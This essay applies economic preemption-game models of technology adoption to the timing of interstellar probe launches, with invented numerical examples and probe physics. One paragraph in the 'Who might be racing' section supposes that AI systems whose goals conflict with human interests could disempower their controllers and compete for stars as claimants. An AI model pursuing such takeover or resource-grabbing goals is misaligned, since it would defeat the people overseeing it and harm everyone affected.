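# Preemption Games and the Launch of Interstellar Colonization Probes

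## Rival launchers, the reachable universe and games of timing

An interstellar colonization probe is an uncrewed spacecraft, not yet built by anyone, that would travel to another star and settle it for whoever launched the probe. If only one party on Earth could send such probes, its launch date would depend on engineering and how long it was willing to wait. If several parties could send them, each would also have to consider that a quicker rival might take the stars it wanted. Economists call this kind of contest a preemption game, a game of timing in which each player would like to wait but would rather move first than second. Their models mostly concern firms deciding when to enter a market or adopt a technology. Hardly anyone has published on preemption games and interstellar probes together, so much of the analysis combining them is analogy or arithmetic on assumed numbers.

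### Self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe carries the machinery and information to build copies of itself from material it finds on arrival. After settling one star, it can send copies to neighbouring stars, and those copies can do the same. Because the number of probes grows by doubling, the size of a galaxy is less of an obstacle than it looks. One probe becomes 100 billion after about 37 doublings, roughly one for each star in a large galaxy, though crossing such a galaxy would still take 100,000 years or more.

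In 2013, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a design for colonizing other galaxies. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) summarizes how a civilization could use a small fraction of one solar system to send replicating probes to every galaxy within reach, then repeat the process inside each galaxy to settle its stars. They meant to prove that this is physically possible and did not look for the fastest method.

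Nobody knows how small such a probe could be. The payloads that Sandberg lists from earlier work range from 500 tons to less than a millionth of a gram. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think of the payload as a "seed" and see no obvious lower limit above ten grams or so, since storage as compact as DNA could hold the synaptic maps of a million people in about two grams. They estimate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes, about one per reachable galaxy, to 99% of the speed of light would take a minimum of less than a minute of the Sun's output. The actual requirement would be higher because the probes must also stop. By Sandberg's figures, a probe travelling at 94% of light speed must weigh nearly six times its payload to brake with a perfect photon rocket, and far more with a fusion engine, unless a magnetic sail or the expansion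 of the universe slows it without fuel. But even a thousand times the minimum energy would be less than a day of the Sun's output.

### Who might be racing

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the means to settle other star systems to arrive soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual work. They argue that AIs doing research would multiply the world's research effort, probably producing a century of technical progress in less than a decade. Industry in space would follow, and interstellar settlement perhaps not long after.

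They argue that the first country or company to take resources beyond Earth could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance, without using force or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Their precedent is Russia, whose territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology. The resources in space are much larger, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The most important thing we'll ever do*, also links explosive growth to a race in which whoever gets to space first gains vast resources and may lock in the values people happen to hold at the time.

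The United States and SpaceX currently stand out in space launch. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts five of every six American launches as SpaceX's. In a podcast episode announced in November by *ForeWord* (2026), the newsletter of the research institute Forethought, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether Washington could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. They also discuss the advantages of industrializing the solar system first, including scarce orbital slots and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. But a lead in rockets is only weak evidence of a lead in self-replicating machinery, which may depend more on who has the best AI.

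AI systems themselves are the remaining candidates. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover as a separate danger, in which systems whose goals conflict with human interests disempower the people trying to control them. They do not list such systems among the claimants in their discussion of space. Including them is a small inference, since a system with ambitious goals of its own would have as much use for stars as a government would, and several such systems with different goals could be rivals.

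### What a year's delay costs a lone launcher

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A probe bound for a distant galaxy is chasing something that recedes faster and faster, and beyond a certain distance even light never catches up. The galaxies inside that distance make up the reachable universe. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the affectable universe and gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside. (MacAskill and Moorhouse say 10 billion. Galaxy counts are rough, and Ord rounded his own up from 17.5 billion.)

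The radius of the reachable universe is the difference between two distances, both measured on a grid that stretches with space. Light that left at the Big Bang would travel 62.9 billion light years over all of time, and it would have covered 46.4 billion of them by now. Light that leaves today can travel the remaining 16.5 billion, and light that leaves next year can travel about one light year less. When a sphere's radius shrinks slightly, its volume shrinks by about three times the same proportion, so the reachable volume falls each year by three parts in 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5 billion. That is a loss of about three galaxies a year.

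Probes travelling at a steady tenth of light speed could reach only a tenth of the radius, and so a thousandth of the volume. But delay shrinks this smaller sphere at nearly the same proportional rate as the full one.

In an earlier book, *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejected the idea that losing three galaxies a year calls for "a grand strategy of haste", arguing that the relative loss is what matters. Waiting a million years forfeits about 0.02% of the reachable universe, waiting 100 million years about 2%, and waiting a billion years a fifth. One more year of work therefore makes up for the lost galaxies if it improves what a civilization would achieve in each remaining galaxy, or its chance of surviving to launch, by one part in 5 billion. An increase in probe speed of about one part in 16 billion would also be enough, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

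Ord's calculation covers little beyond the loss of receding galaxies. Stars also burn fuel during a delay, though he thinks this loss is insignificant if settlers can extract a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, for instance by dropping it into black holes. Danger at home could matter much more. If we assume a one-in-a-million chance each year that a disaster destroys the civilization before it launches anything, the expected loss is about 5,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion. A lone launcher's reason to hurry, if it had one, would probably be this risk or impatience to enjoy the results.

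The cosmology is less settled than it was when Ord wrote. He assumed that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports evidence from a survey of millions of galaxies that the expansion is slowing, with a remote possibility that it will one day reverse. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covers the final results of another survey, twenty years in the making, which also do not quite fit the leading theory. However, Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, had reported in June that the acceleration was holding up. The dispute may matter little for the launch decision. Ord found roughly the same picture for a range of weaker kinds of dark energy that still accelerate the expansion. If the acceleration stopped for good, the limit on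 reachable galaxies would disappear and even less would be lost by waiting. A collapse, or a runaway expansion that tore galaxies apart, would set a deadline, but nothing in these findings suggests one within centuries.

### Why first arrival might settle ownership

If there is a rival, a late launcher stands to lose whatever the rival has already taken. How much it loses depends on whether getting somewhere first means keeping it. If it does not, and the late launcher's equally fast probes follow a year behind, the early launcher's only secure gain is the three or so galaxies that the late launcher can no longer reach because of the delay.

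MacAskill and Moorhouse think the defender of a star system probably has the advantage. Attackers must cross enormous distances, and have less to fight over when trade and messages take years. The defender can also surround its star with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything arriving at close to light speed. They are tentative about this, since they know of no standard treatment of the question, and they note that popular depictions of interstellar war tend to favour whoever strikes first.

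Sandberg also treats claims as secure, but for different reasons. He assumes that claimed resources are inviolable, partly because a civilization able to convert matter into energy could destroy what it holds rather than surrender it, so an invader would spend resources on the attack and gain nothing. He allows an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. This exception is important because the threat would not deter an enemy content to see the star wasted. Deterrence also requires that the threat be believable.

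Neither argument protects a probe that has just landed. A dust cloud takes time to make, and so presumably does the equipment for scorching a whole system, so the first arrival needs enough of a lead to prepare them. Nobody knows how long that would take. The settlement also has to remain loyal to the launcher. Ord points out that over such timescales a civilization's values could drift so far that its original aims fail, in which case the star would serve someone else's aims. The order of arrival matters here, and it can differ from the order of launch if a later probe is faster.

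### Games of timing

Two neighbours know of the same blackberry hedge on a public lane. The berries are hard and sour at the start of August and at their best by the end. Either neighbour alone would wait until then, but whoever picks first gets most of the crop, so each has a reason to go the day before the other. As both work this out, the picking date moves earlier, until the berries are so sour that picking first is no better than letting the other person go ahead and gathering the leftovers once they ripen. That day is the preemption date. The neighbour who picks first is the leader and the other is the follower; with probes, the leader is the player who launches first. The leader's part of the crop is the first-mover share, and the larger it is, the worse it is to be second.

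Now suppose that brambles have grown across the lane and somebody has to give up a Saturday to cut them back. Both neighbours want the lane clear, but each would rather the other did the cutting, so they wait until one of them gives in. Economists call this kind of timing game a war of attrition. The follower does better than the leader, so the move tends to come too late, whereas in the hedge example it came too early.

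Economists use "rent" to mean the value of a claim minus the effort and resources spent obtaining it, such as the value of the berries minus the trouble of picking them. Rent dissipation is the loss of that surplus through the contest itself. The neighbours can lose it by picking the berries while they are still sour. They can also lose it by guarding the hedge from four in the morning until the berries ripen, which gets them good fruit but deprives them of sleep.

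A race to launch probes can cause both kinds of loss. A probe that leaves early may be slow or fragile, or may carry instructions that its makers would have changed after another decade's thought. Probe quality is the fraction of a claim's possible value that a probe launched at a given date would realize, and launching hastily reduces it. A race can also consume matter and energy that the winner would otherwise have kept. The analogy is weaker on timing, since both neighbours know when blackberries ripen, but nobody knows when probe technology will be ready.

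Whether rivals would race to launch probes or wait for each other depends on whether the leader or the follower comes out ahead, and that could change from one decade to the next. Sandberg considers a similar problem, in which two groups race from the same starting point, but he works from energy budgets and speeds rather than the economists' models. We still need to determine when competition would change the launch date and how much of the value at stake would be lost as a result.

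Some expect rivals to launch too early, because spending a year improving the probe risks losing the whole claim. Others expect them to wait, since a better probe sent later may arrive sooner. There is also disagreement about how much expansion consumes. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition drives settlers to consume more and more of what they claim, while Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses only a small part of one solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that international agreements made far enough in advance could replace the race.

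## The case that competition brings launches forward

The argument that rivals would launch too early comes from two economic models from the early 1980s. In both, two firms decide when to buy a new machine, under similar assumptions about costs and profits. In Jennifer Reinganum's model, each firm picks a date at the outset and keeps to it. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole let the firms watch each other and respond, and found that this can make them buy too soon.

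### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two identical firms deciding when to adopt a new machine that lowers production costs. A firm that waits misses out on extra profit, but the machine may become cheaper to install. A firm that adopts before its rival can expect substantial profits at the rival's expense.

Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, uses a model with four levels of yearly profit. Each firm earns P0 while neither has the machine. When only one firm has it, that firm earns PL and the other earns PF. Once both have it, each earns P2. Hoppe assumes that PL > P2 > P0 > PF and that PL − P0 is larger than P2 − PF, so adopting first adds more to a firm's profit than adopting second.

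Each firm commits to an adoption date at the start and cannot change it. It should wait as long as another year's delay saves more on installation than it costs in profit. Each year of delay costs the leader PL − P0 in profit but the follower only P2 − PF, so the leader adopts sooner. Identical firms therefore adopt at different dates, and the leader earns more. A companion article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981), found that firms in industries with many firms also adopt one after another, even as the number of firms grows without limit.

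For a numerical example, we can use the parameters behind the graphs in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (2014). A firm earns 440 a year if it alone has invested, 300 if both have, and nothing until it invests. The interest rate is 10%, and the cost of investing starts at 20,000 and falls at 24% a year. With dates fixed in advance, the leader invests after 11.4 years and the follower after 13.0. Their payoffs, discounted to the start, are about 611 and 577.

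The follower would like to swap places with the leader but cannot do so by moving earlier, because the leader would still invest at 11.4 years as planned. The follower would then pay a higher price for a few days alone in the market. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, points out that this is odd, because a firm that has just lost first place would do better to postpone its purchase, but Reinganum's firms cannot. The equivalent for probes would be two launchers whose rockets leave on preset dates whatever the other does.

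### Rivals that watch and respond

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) removed the fixed dates. Firms in their model see a rival's purchase immediately and can revise their own plans at any time, but they cannot undo a purchase. Once one firm has adopted, the other has no rival left to beat, so it picks the date that suits it best. Both firms can work out that date beforehand, so each firm's payoff depends only on who moves first and when.

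Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's version, in which firms earn nothing before they invest, gives the simplest formulas. Let T be the follower's best date, r the interest rate, and c(t) the cost of investing at date t, discounted to the start. If the first move comes at some date t before T, the payoffs are:

- Leader: L(t) = (PL/r)(e^(−rt) − e^(−rT)) + (P2/r)e^(−rT) − c(t)
- Follower: F(t) = (P2/r)e^(−rT) − c(T)
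- Each of two joint movers: M(t) = (P2/r)e^(−rt) − c(t)

The leader has the market to itself from t until T and shares it afterwards. The follower earns only from T onwards but pays a lower price. If two firms move together before T, each pays the higher early price without ever having the market to itself.

At the start, the machine costs so much that L is below F, and nobody wants to lead. As the price falls, L rises, crosses F at the preemption date, and peaks at the leader's preferred date. It then falls back to meet F at T. In the numerical example, the peak is at 11.4 years, which is also when a firm with no rival would invest.

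Now suppose one firm plans to invest at 11.4 years. Its rival, facing 577 as the follower, can get almost 611 by investing a day earlier. The first firm can see this coming, so the planned date moves back, as it did with the blackberries, for as long as leading pays more than following. It stops at the preemption date, where

(PL/r)(e^(−rt) − e^(−rT)) = c(t) − c(T).

The left side is the income from having the market alone, and the right side is the extra cost of buying early. With these figures, the two are equal at about 10.1 years. One firm invests at 10.1 years and the other at 13.0. Each firm is equally likely to be the first to invest, and each gets 577.

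This is rent equalization. The leader has spent its advantage of 34 on a higher price for the machine. Both firms still make money, so equal rents need not be zero, and here the rush costs the leader only about 6% of its payoff. Preemption can also hurt the follower if a firm without the machine loses customers as soon as its rival has one, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's own model. Hoppe notes that each firm may then end up worse off than if one of them could credibly promise not to preempt the other.

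Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, isolated the cause of the haste by solving a related model twice. When they assigned the roles of leader and follower beforehand, the leader adopted at the best date for the two firms together. When the firms had to compete for the lead, the leader adopted too early. One of their examples is satellite communications, where early operators could secure the more useful radio frequencies. This is about the closest example to space colonization in this literature, though much less is at stake than in a contest for galaxies.

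### Where the result gives way

Fudenberg and Tirole found that rents need not be equal with more than two firms. After the first adoption, the remaining firms still compete over when to adopt, and the outcome affects what the first adopter earns. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler showed that rents are equal for any number of firms, but only by assuming that a firm's income before it invests does not depend on how many others have already invested.

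Extra rivals do not necessarily bring the first investment forward. If we add a third firm to the numerical example, and each firm earns 150 a year once all three have invested, the first investment comes at about 11.0 years instead of 10.1. The other two firms would compete so hard to be second that the leader would have too little time alone in the market to justify paying extra to invest earlier. Two firms invest together at 11.0 years, and the third waits until 15.9. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, proved that adding competitors beyond two never brings the first entry forward in a standard market where firms compete on quantity.

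Even two firms can sometimes avoid the rush. If the machine mostly helps its owner take customers from the other firm, both gain little once both have it, so they would prefer to adopt together much later, when it is cheap. Neither gains by adopting early if the other would respond at once. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that a range of late joint dates can be equilibria, provided that adopting together eventually pays at least as well as leading ever did. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, adds that this is likely when the follower's best response doesn't involve a long delay. The early race is also an equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Tirole thought the best of the joint dates was the more reasonable prediction.

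These late dates depend on firms responding to each other instantly. Steg divided time into separate dates and found only one equilibrium in which identical firms behave identically. As he made the gaps between dates smaller, this equilibrium approached the early race. The late joint dates remain possible only if firms ignore very small gains, because a firm that moves one date early always has the market to itself for a moment.

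Continuous time also creates a technical problem with ties. A firm has reason to adopt at the preemption date only if waiting would lose it the lead, so its rival must be ready to adopt immediately afterwards. But continuous time has no next moment, and if both firms are certain to adopt at the same time, each gets M, which is worse than following.

Fudenberg and Tirole's solution was to have each firm move with probability (L − F)/(L − M) in an imagined rapid series of rounds, until at least one does. Suppose two people can grab the same dollar. Whoever grabs it alone keeps it, and if both grab, each loses a dollar. The formula gives each person a one-half probability of grabbing in each round. Each then has a one-third chance of winning the dollar, one third of being too late and one third of a collision, so the average payoff is zero, the same as not playing. At the preemption date, L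 equals F, so the chance of a collision is zero.

Tsay (2012), in *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, showed that Fudenberg and Tirole's assumptions do not guarantee that this equilibrium exists. However, Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, proved existence for preemption games in general, using their own definition of strategies, and Steg's calendar version leads to the same outcome as Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 paper. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler avoid the problem by assuming that when firms move at the same time, a coin toss picks one to go ahead and the other can reconsider. The early race therefore seems to hold as a result for two players with smooth payoff curves.

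### A launch race with assumed numbers

The numbers in this illustration are invented because nobody has published a forecast of how quickly interstellar probes would improve. Two identical rivals start developing probes in year 0. A probe launched t years later has quality q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/20), which is zero at the start, 63% after 20 years and 95% after 60.

The first to launch gets a share s of the stars, however short its lead, and the follower gets the remaining 1 − s. The follower no longer has a rival to beat, so it waits until its probes are mature and realizes essentially the full value of its share. A poor probe permanently spoils the leader's claim, so the leader cannot try again. Any value it fails to realize is lost to everyone.

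The leader's payoff is s·q(t) and the follower's is 1 − s. By the same stepping back as before, the first launch comes when

s·q(t) = 1 − s.

Quality at launch is therefore (1 − s)/s, and the date is 20 × ln(s/(2s − 1)) years.

| First-mover share (s) | Probe quality at first launch | Date of first launch | Payoff to each rival | Share of total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | 22 years | 0.40 | 20% |
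| 0.75 | 33% | 8 years | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 2.4 years | 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.2 years | 0.01 | 98% |

The last column follows from rent equalization. Both rivals end up with 1 − s, so together they get 2(1 − s), and the share of the total value lost is 2s − 1. All of the loss comes out of the leader's claim. The share lost doesn't depend on the speed of technical progress. If probes took ten times as long to improve, the first launch would come ten times later, but the rivals would lose the same share.

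A lone launcher with the same technology would wait much longer. Suppose it loses one billionth of the prize for each year it waits. It should then wait until another year's improvement is also worth only a billionth, which happens when e^(−t/20)/20 = 10⁻⁹, or after about 355 years. Ord's estimate of the loss from cosmic expansion is five times smaller, which would lengthen the wait to about 387 years. Danger at home would shorten it, but even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, a lone launcher would wait about 79 years, compared with 8 years in a race for three quarters of the stars.

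When s = 1/2, launching early gains nothing. The leader gets half the stars with probes of whatever quality it has reached, and the follower gets the other half with better probes, so leading becomes as good as following only when quality reaches 1. When s is below 1/2, the follower does better at every date, even if both sides have perfect probes, and the race becomes a war of attrition. This could happen if, for example, faster probes sent later arrived before the early ones.

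A lot depends on s, and nobody knows what it would be. The main reason to expect a high value is that self-replicating machinery grows exponentially. If it doubled every month, a year's head start would give one side 4,096 times as much machinery as the other. If arriving first is enough to keep a star, even a short lead could decide who gets nearly all the stars targeted by equally fast rival probes.

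### The assumptions behind the early launch

The example relies on several assumptions that might not be true of a real contest:

- The leader gets its full share however short its lead, and keeps it.
- Nobody can repair or retake a claim that a poor probe has spoiled.
- Later probes do not overtake earlier ones.
- There are only two rivals. They are equally capable, and each knows that the other is willing to go first.
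- Neither can bind itself to wait, and waiting costs almost nothing.
- Probes start out so poor that nobody wants to launch at first.

The assumption about short leads is probably the least realistic. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes a market in which the leader's share grows with its lead. A follower that enters immediately gets half the market, while one that enters two periods later gets only 18%. If the stars were divided this way, with each period lasting a year, two launchers could both wait for mature probes. If one launched early, the other would launch at once and still get half, so the first would gain nothing and be stuck with worse probes. Waiting together would resemble Fudenberg and Tirole's late joint adoption.

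But if the other rival took even a week to respond, the jumper would get slightly more than half, and the stepping back would start again. It would continue until quality was rising so fast that another week's work was worth more than a week's lead. With the same formula for quality, that happens after about two years, when quality is only 9%. Both rivals would launch at almost the same time and waste about 91% of the value. So when the share depends on the lead, the outcome can be much better than in the basic example, but it can also be much worse than in most rows of the table, because the follower now has to hurry as well.

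A third competitor could also do more harm here than in the market models. Suppose the leader takes 60% of the stars and two followers take 20% each, instead of one follower taking 40%. Because a follower now gets less, the first launch comes at 8 years instead of 22, and the loss doubles to 40%. In a market, later entrants reduce the leader's profits and make leading less attractive, but the leader in this example keeps its stars however many others launch after it.

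The race might also begin late. If a burst of AI research suddenly produced a probe of 60% quality, and the leader's share were 75%, both sides would want to launch that same day. They would split the stars and get 0.3 each, more than the 0.25 each would get from a slow race starting at zero quality, because neither could have launched a worse probe earlier.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a preemption game about rivals deploying artificial general intelligence to argue that even a very large shared danger wouldn't make both sides more careful. If a failed deployment would ruin everyone, the expected loss appears in the payoffs of both the leader and the follower. It cancels when we set the two payoffs equal, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't change the date of the first move. Tan thinks the result extends to other races with a shared risk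 and a large prize for the winner, and suggests the weaponization of space as one possibility.

The same cancellation works in the launch example. Suppose a bad probe does harm H to both rivals with probability 1 − q. The leader's payoff becomes s·q − (1 − q)H and the follower's becomes 1 − s − (1 − q)H. These are still equal when s·q = 1 − s. This result depends on the harm falling equally on both rivals. If a bad probe would hurt its own launcher more, the launcher would wait longer. Tan also contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race at all and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is larger than the advantage of going first. The disagreement is largely about whether the race has already begun.

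Mild goodwill between the rivals cancels out in much the same way. If each rival values the other's stars at a fraction v of its own, the leader gets s·q + v(1 − s) and the follower gets 1 − s + v·s·q. For any v below 1, these payoffs are equal at the same date as before. The reason to race would disappear only if the rivals valued each other's stars as much as their own.

Each side must also be able to act on its threat to go first. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite a 1988 result by David Mills, who found that firms can keep almost all of a monopolist's profit if they have to invest in separate steps, which makes threatening to enter costly. Launching probes might well require years of visible construction, which would make it more like Mills's case than like buying a machine.

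Finally, the players have to follow the reasoning all the way back to the preemption date. Hendricks describes McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. Theory predicts that the first player will stop immediately, but that happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted a model in which players thought there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would never stop first. Governments or AI systems with galaxies at stake might reason more carefully than the volunteers, though they could have doubts about each other too.

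Some evidence of preemption comes from American newspapers in the 1960s, when many were switching to offset presses. Hoppe cites a study by David Genesove, which found that where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than papers that still had a rival. This supports the idea that competition speeds up adoption, but it doesn't show that the newspapers moved as early as the theory predicts.

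## The case that rivals would wait

If engines keep improving, a probe that leaves later may be fast enough to pass an earlier one on the way. The side that launched first would then have used its energy and still arrived second. This would weaken the argument for an early race, which depends on the first side to launch also being the first to arrive. Rivals who understood this might wait until probe speeds had almost stopped rising, which would also give them time to fix other faults.

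### The wait calculation

In a 1944 science fiction story by A. E. van Vogt, travellers take 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and find it settled by people who left Earth after them. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when to leave to avoid being overtaken. The time until arrival is the wait before launch plus the length of the trip, which gets shorter as speeds increase. At first, each year of waiting shortens the trip by more than a year. Later, it shortens the trip by less than a year. A probe that leaves at the changeover arrives earlier than one that leaves on any other date.

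That launch date is the overtaking date. A later, faster probe can beat any probe launched before that date, but no probe launched after it will arrive sooner than one launched on it. Kennedy's example was a six-light-year trip to Barnard's Star. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the trip then takes 145 years.

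Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much shorter waits than Kennedy by assuming faster progress. Kennedy had assumed that speeds double every century, but Heller used the rate between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, when top speeds doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, if a trip would take 100 years with today's engines, the best time to start is in 33 years, when it will take 22. The same 22 years applies to any more distant target, because when speeds grow exponentially, the best time to leave is when the trip has shrunk to the time speed takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). If a star is already within 22 years' travel, waiting only delays the arrival. Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate dramatically change the results.

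Distant targets call for longer waits. Smith (2022), in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*, considered slower progress, with speed rising by 15 kilometres per second every century. The first probe to reach one of the nearest stars would leave about 2,700 years into the programme and arrive some 74,000 years before the probe that was launched first. For a star 100 light years away, the first probe to arrive would leave after 14,000 years.

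These waits do end. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) discusses the worry that every probe will be surpassed by a later one with more modern equipment. It presents this as an obstacle to launching at all, but accepts that there is a best launch date, partly because relativity limits speed.

In *The Wait Calculation*, Kennedy (2013) expects that missions will compete, that no international law will operate between the stars, and that colonists will be able to escape predators only by calculating their departure dates precisely. But the calculation involves only dates and speeds, so working out what two rivals would do while watching each other requires further analysis.

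### How speed depends on resources

Sandberg looked at a race between groups with far better technology, who can convert matter completely into energy. Suppose a group has a stock of mass, makes a fraction f of it into probes and uses the rest to power them. If each probe gets an equal share of the energy, its speed is

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Making half the mass into probes gives 87% of light speed, and making a tenth of it into probes gives 99.5%. From there, a group that builds a tenth as many probes gets about a hundred times closer to light speed. Each group therefore has to choose between many slow probes and a few fast ones.

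A lone group that wanted to fill a sphere of space as soon as possible would send its probes to the nearest stars slowly, so that every probe arrived at the same time. Any energy used to reach the near stars sooner would be better used to speed up the probes to the far ones. A rival makes this plan risky, since it could easily reach the nearby stars before the slow probes do.

Probes also have to stop. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, explains that braking squares the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass. A rocket that must start at 100 times its final mass to get up to speed must start at 10,000 times its final mass if it also has to stop. Sandberg's probes get their launch energy from home and need fuel only for braking, but by his formula, a probe stopping from 87% of light speed with a fusion rocket must still weigh about 64,000 times its payload.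 A magnetic sail could brake against the charged particles between the stars, but Bailer-Jones expects such sails to be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and to weigh tonnes.

Dust is another danger. Sandberg's rough test is whether an impact carries enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe. By this test, a one-kilogram probe as strong as diamond would survive hitting a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, which he treats as a plausible hazard, at up to about 63% of light speed, and a ten-kilogram probe would survive at up to about 97%. The problem looks manageable at 5% to 10% of light speed. Bailer-Jones reports simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a spacecraft from all but the largest grains, though nobody has done experiments at those speeds.

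To a fast-moving probe, the gas between the stars acts like a beam of protons. At 94% of light speed, it would deliver about 150 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front, around 110 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. Long, thin probes withstand this heating much better. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could go at 99.995%.

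Braking, dust and radiation together limit how fast a probe can travel, however much energy is available. Nobody knows how high this speed ceiling is. Sandberg thinks heavier shielding could raise it, but only until heating and other effects became too severe.

Below the ceiling, the richer of two groups wins because it can send probes of the same mass to the same stars as its rival and give each one more energy. If the poorer group abandons most of its targets to send a few very fast probes, the richer group can do the same and still arrive first, though it may have to leave some of its own targets for later. This assumes each group can see what the other is doing. At the ceiling, being richer no longer makes a group's probes faster.

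### When a delay pays

Suppose a probe could leave now at speed v1, or leave after a delay d at a higher speed v2. Sandberg's condition for the later probe to arrive first at a target at distance L is

L(1/v1 − 1/v2) > d.

The longer the trip, the smaller the speed gain needed to make up for a year's wait. On a trip of a billion light years at close to light speed, a gain of about one part in a billion saves a year of travel. At half the speed of light, the nearest star is about eight and a half years away, and saving one of those years takes a 13% gain in speed.

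Sandberg concludes that rational rivals might all wait until their technology is mature. If they did, the richer side would win, so a weaker one might prefer to launch early and in secret.

Slow probes also cannot reach most of the territory at stake. As space expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong in which a probe launched at half the speed of light never gets beyond about 4 billion light years. A sphere of that radius contains less than 2% of the volume that light could still reach. If the probe stopped every billion years to gather fuel and speed up again, it would get 86% farther.

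To see how long rivals might wait, we need some invented numbers, since Sandberg gives no launch dates. Assume that the speed ceiling is just below the speed of light, and that in year 0 the fastest probes are 1% slower than the ceiling. This gap shrinks by a factor of e every ten years. If we ignore cosmic expansion, a probe launched in year t towards a target L light years away arrives in about year

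t + L(1 + 0.01e^(−t/10)).

Waiting stops helping when another year of progress saves only one year of travel. This happens when 0.001 × L × e^(−t/10) = 1, so the overtaking date is 10 × ln(L/1,000) years.

The best wait is about 138 years for a target a billion light years away and 46 years for one 100,000 light years away, roughly the width of our galaxy. For anything within 1,000 light years, including the nearest star, a probe should leave at once. Beyond that, every tenfold increase in distance adds 23 years to the wait, which is very little compared with the length of the trip. If one player launches toward the billion-light-year target in year 0 and the other waits 138 years, the second arrives almost 10 million years earlier.

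### The later of two dates

The preemption date matters only if the first to launch can also be the first to arrive. Before the overtaking date, a rival can launch later and still arrive first, so launching first does not secure a lead, however good the probes are. After the overtaking date, each day's delay means a later arrival, so rivals have a reason to race if leading is worth more than following. The first launch with a real chance of winning should therefore come at roughly the later of the two dates.

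We can combine this with the earlier race in which the leader gets 75% of the stars and probe quality is 1 − e^(−t/20). The preemption date in that race was 8 years. Quality here covers what a probe achieves after it arrives, not its speed.

| Target | Overtaking date | First launch | Probe quality at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | At once | 8 years | 33% |
| 100,000 light years away | 46 years | 46 years | 90% |
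| Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light years) | 78 years | 78 years | 98% |
| A billion light years away | 138 years | 138 years | 99.9% |

The race for the nearest star is the same as in the original race. For the other targets, both rivals would probably launch on the overtaking date itself, because a probe that left earlier or later would arrive second. They would then split the stars about equally. At 100,000 light years, each would get half the stars with probes of 90% quality, a payoff of 0.45. A rival that held back would get the follower's payoff of 0.25. Together they would lose 10% of the total value, compared with 50% in the original race.

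A larger follower's share or worse probes would make launching together less attractive. If half the stars, reached with current probes, were worth less than the follower's share, one side would do better to let the other launch first.

In this example, launches would start with the nearest stars and move outwards over more than a century. The early ones would target only a tiny part of the reachable universe. A sphere with a radius of a billion light years holds about 0.02% of it, so almost all the galaxies lie beyond the last row of the table. Even if rivals ruined every star within 1,000 light years by rushing, they could still send excellent probes to nearly everything else. This is a good reason to doubt that a race for the stars would waste most of their value.

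Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) found a similar reward for patience in *Better Late than Early*, which models two firms developing a product that improves as long as they work on it. Sometimes the firms race to be first, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. In other cases, one firm enters early with a basic product while the other keeps improving its own and earns more. The early firm can then choose the date that suits it best, because its rival doesn't want to enter first, and no rent is lost to racing. In one of their examples, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they value quality.

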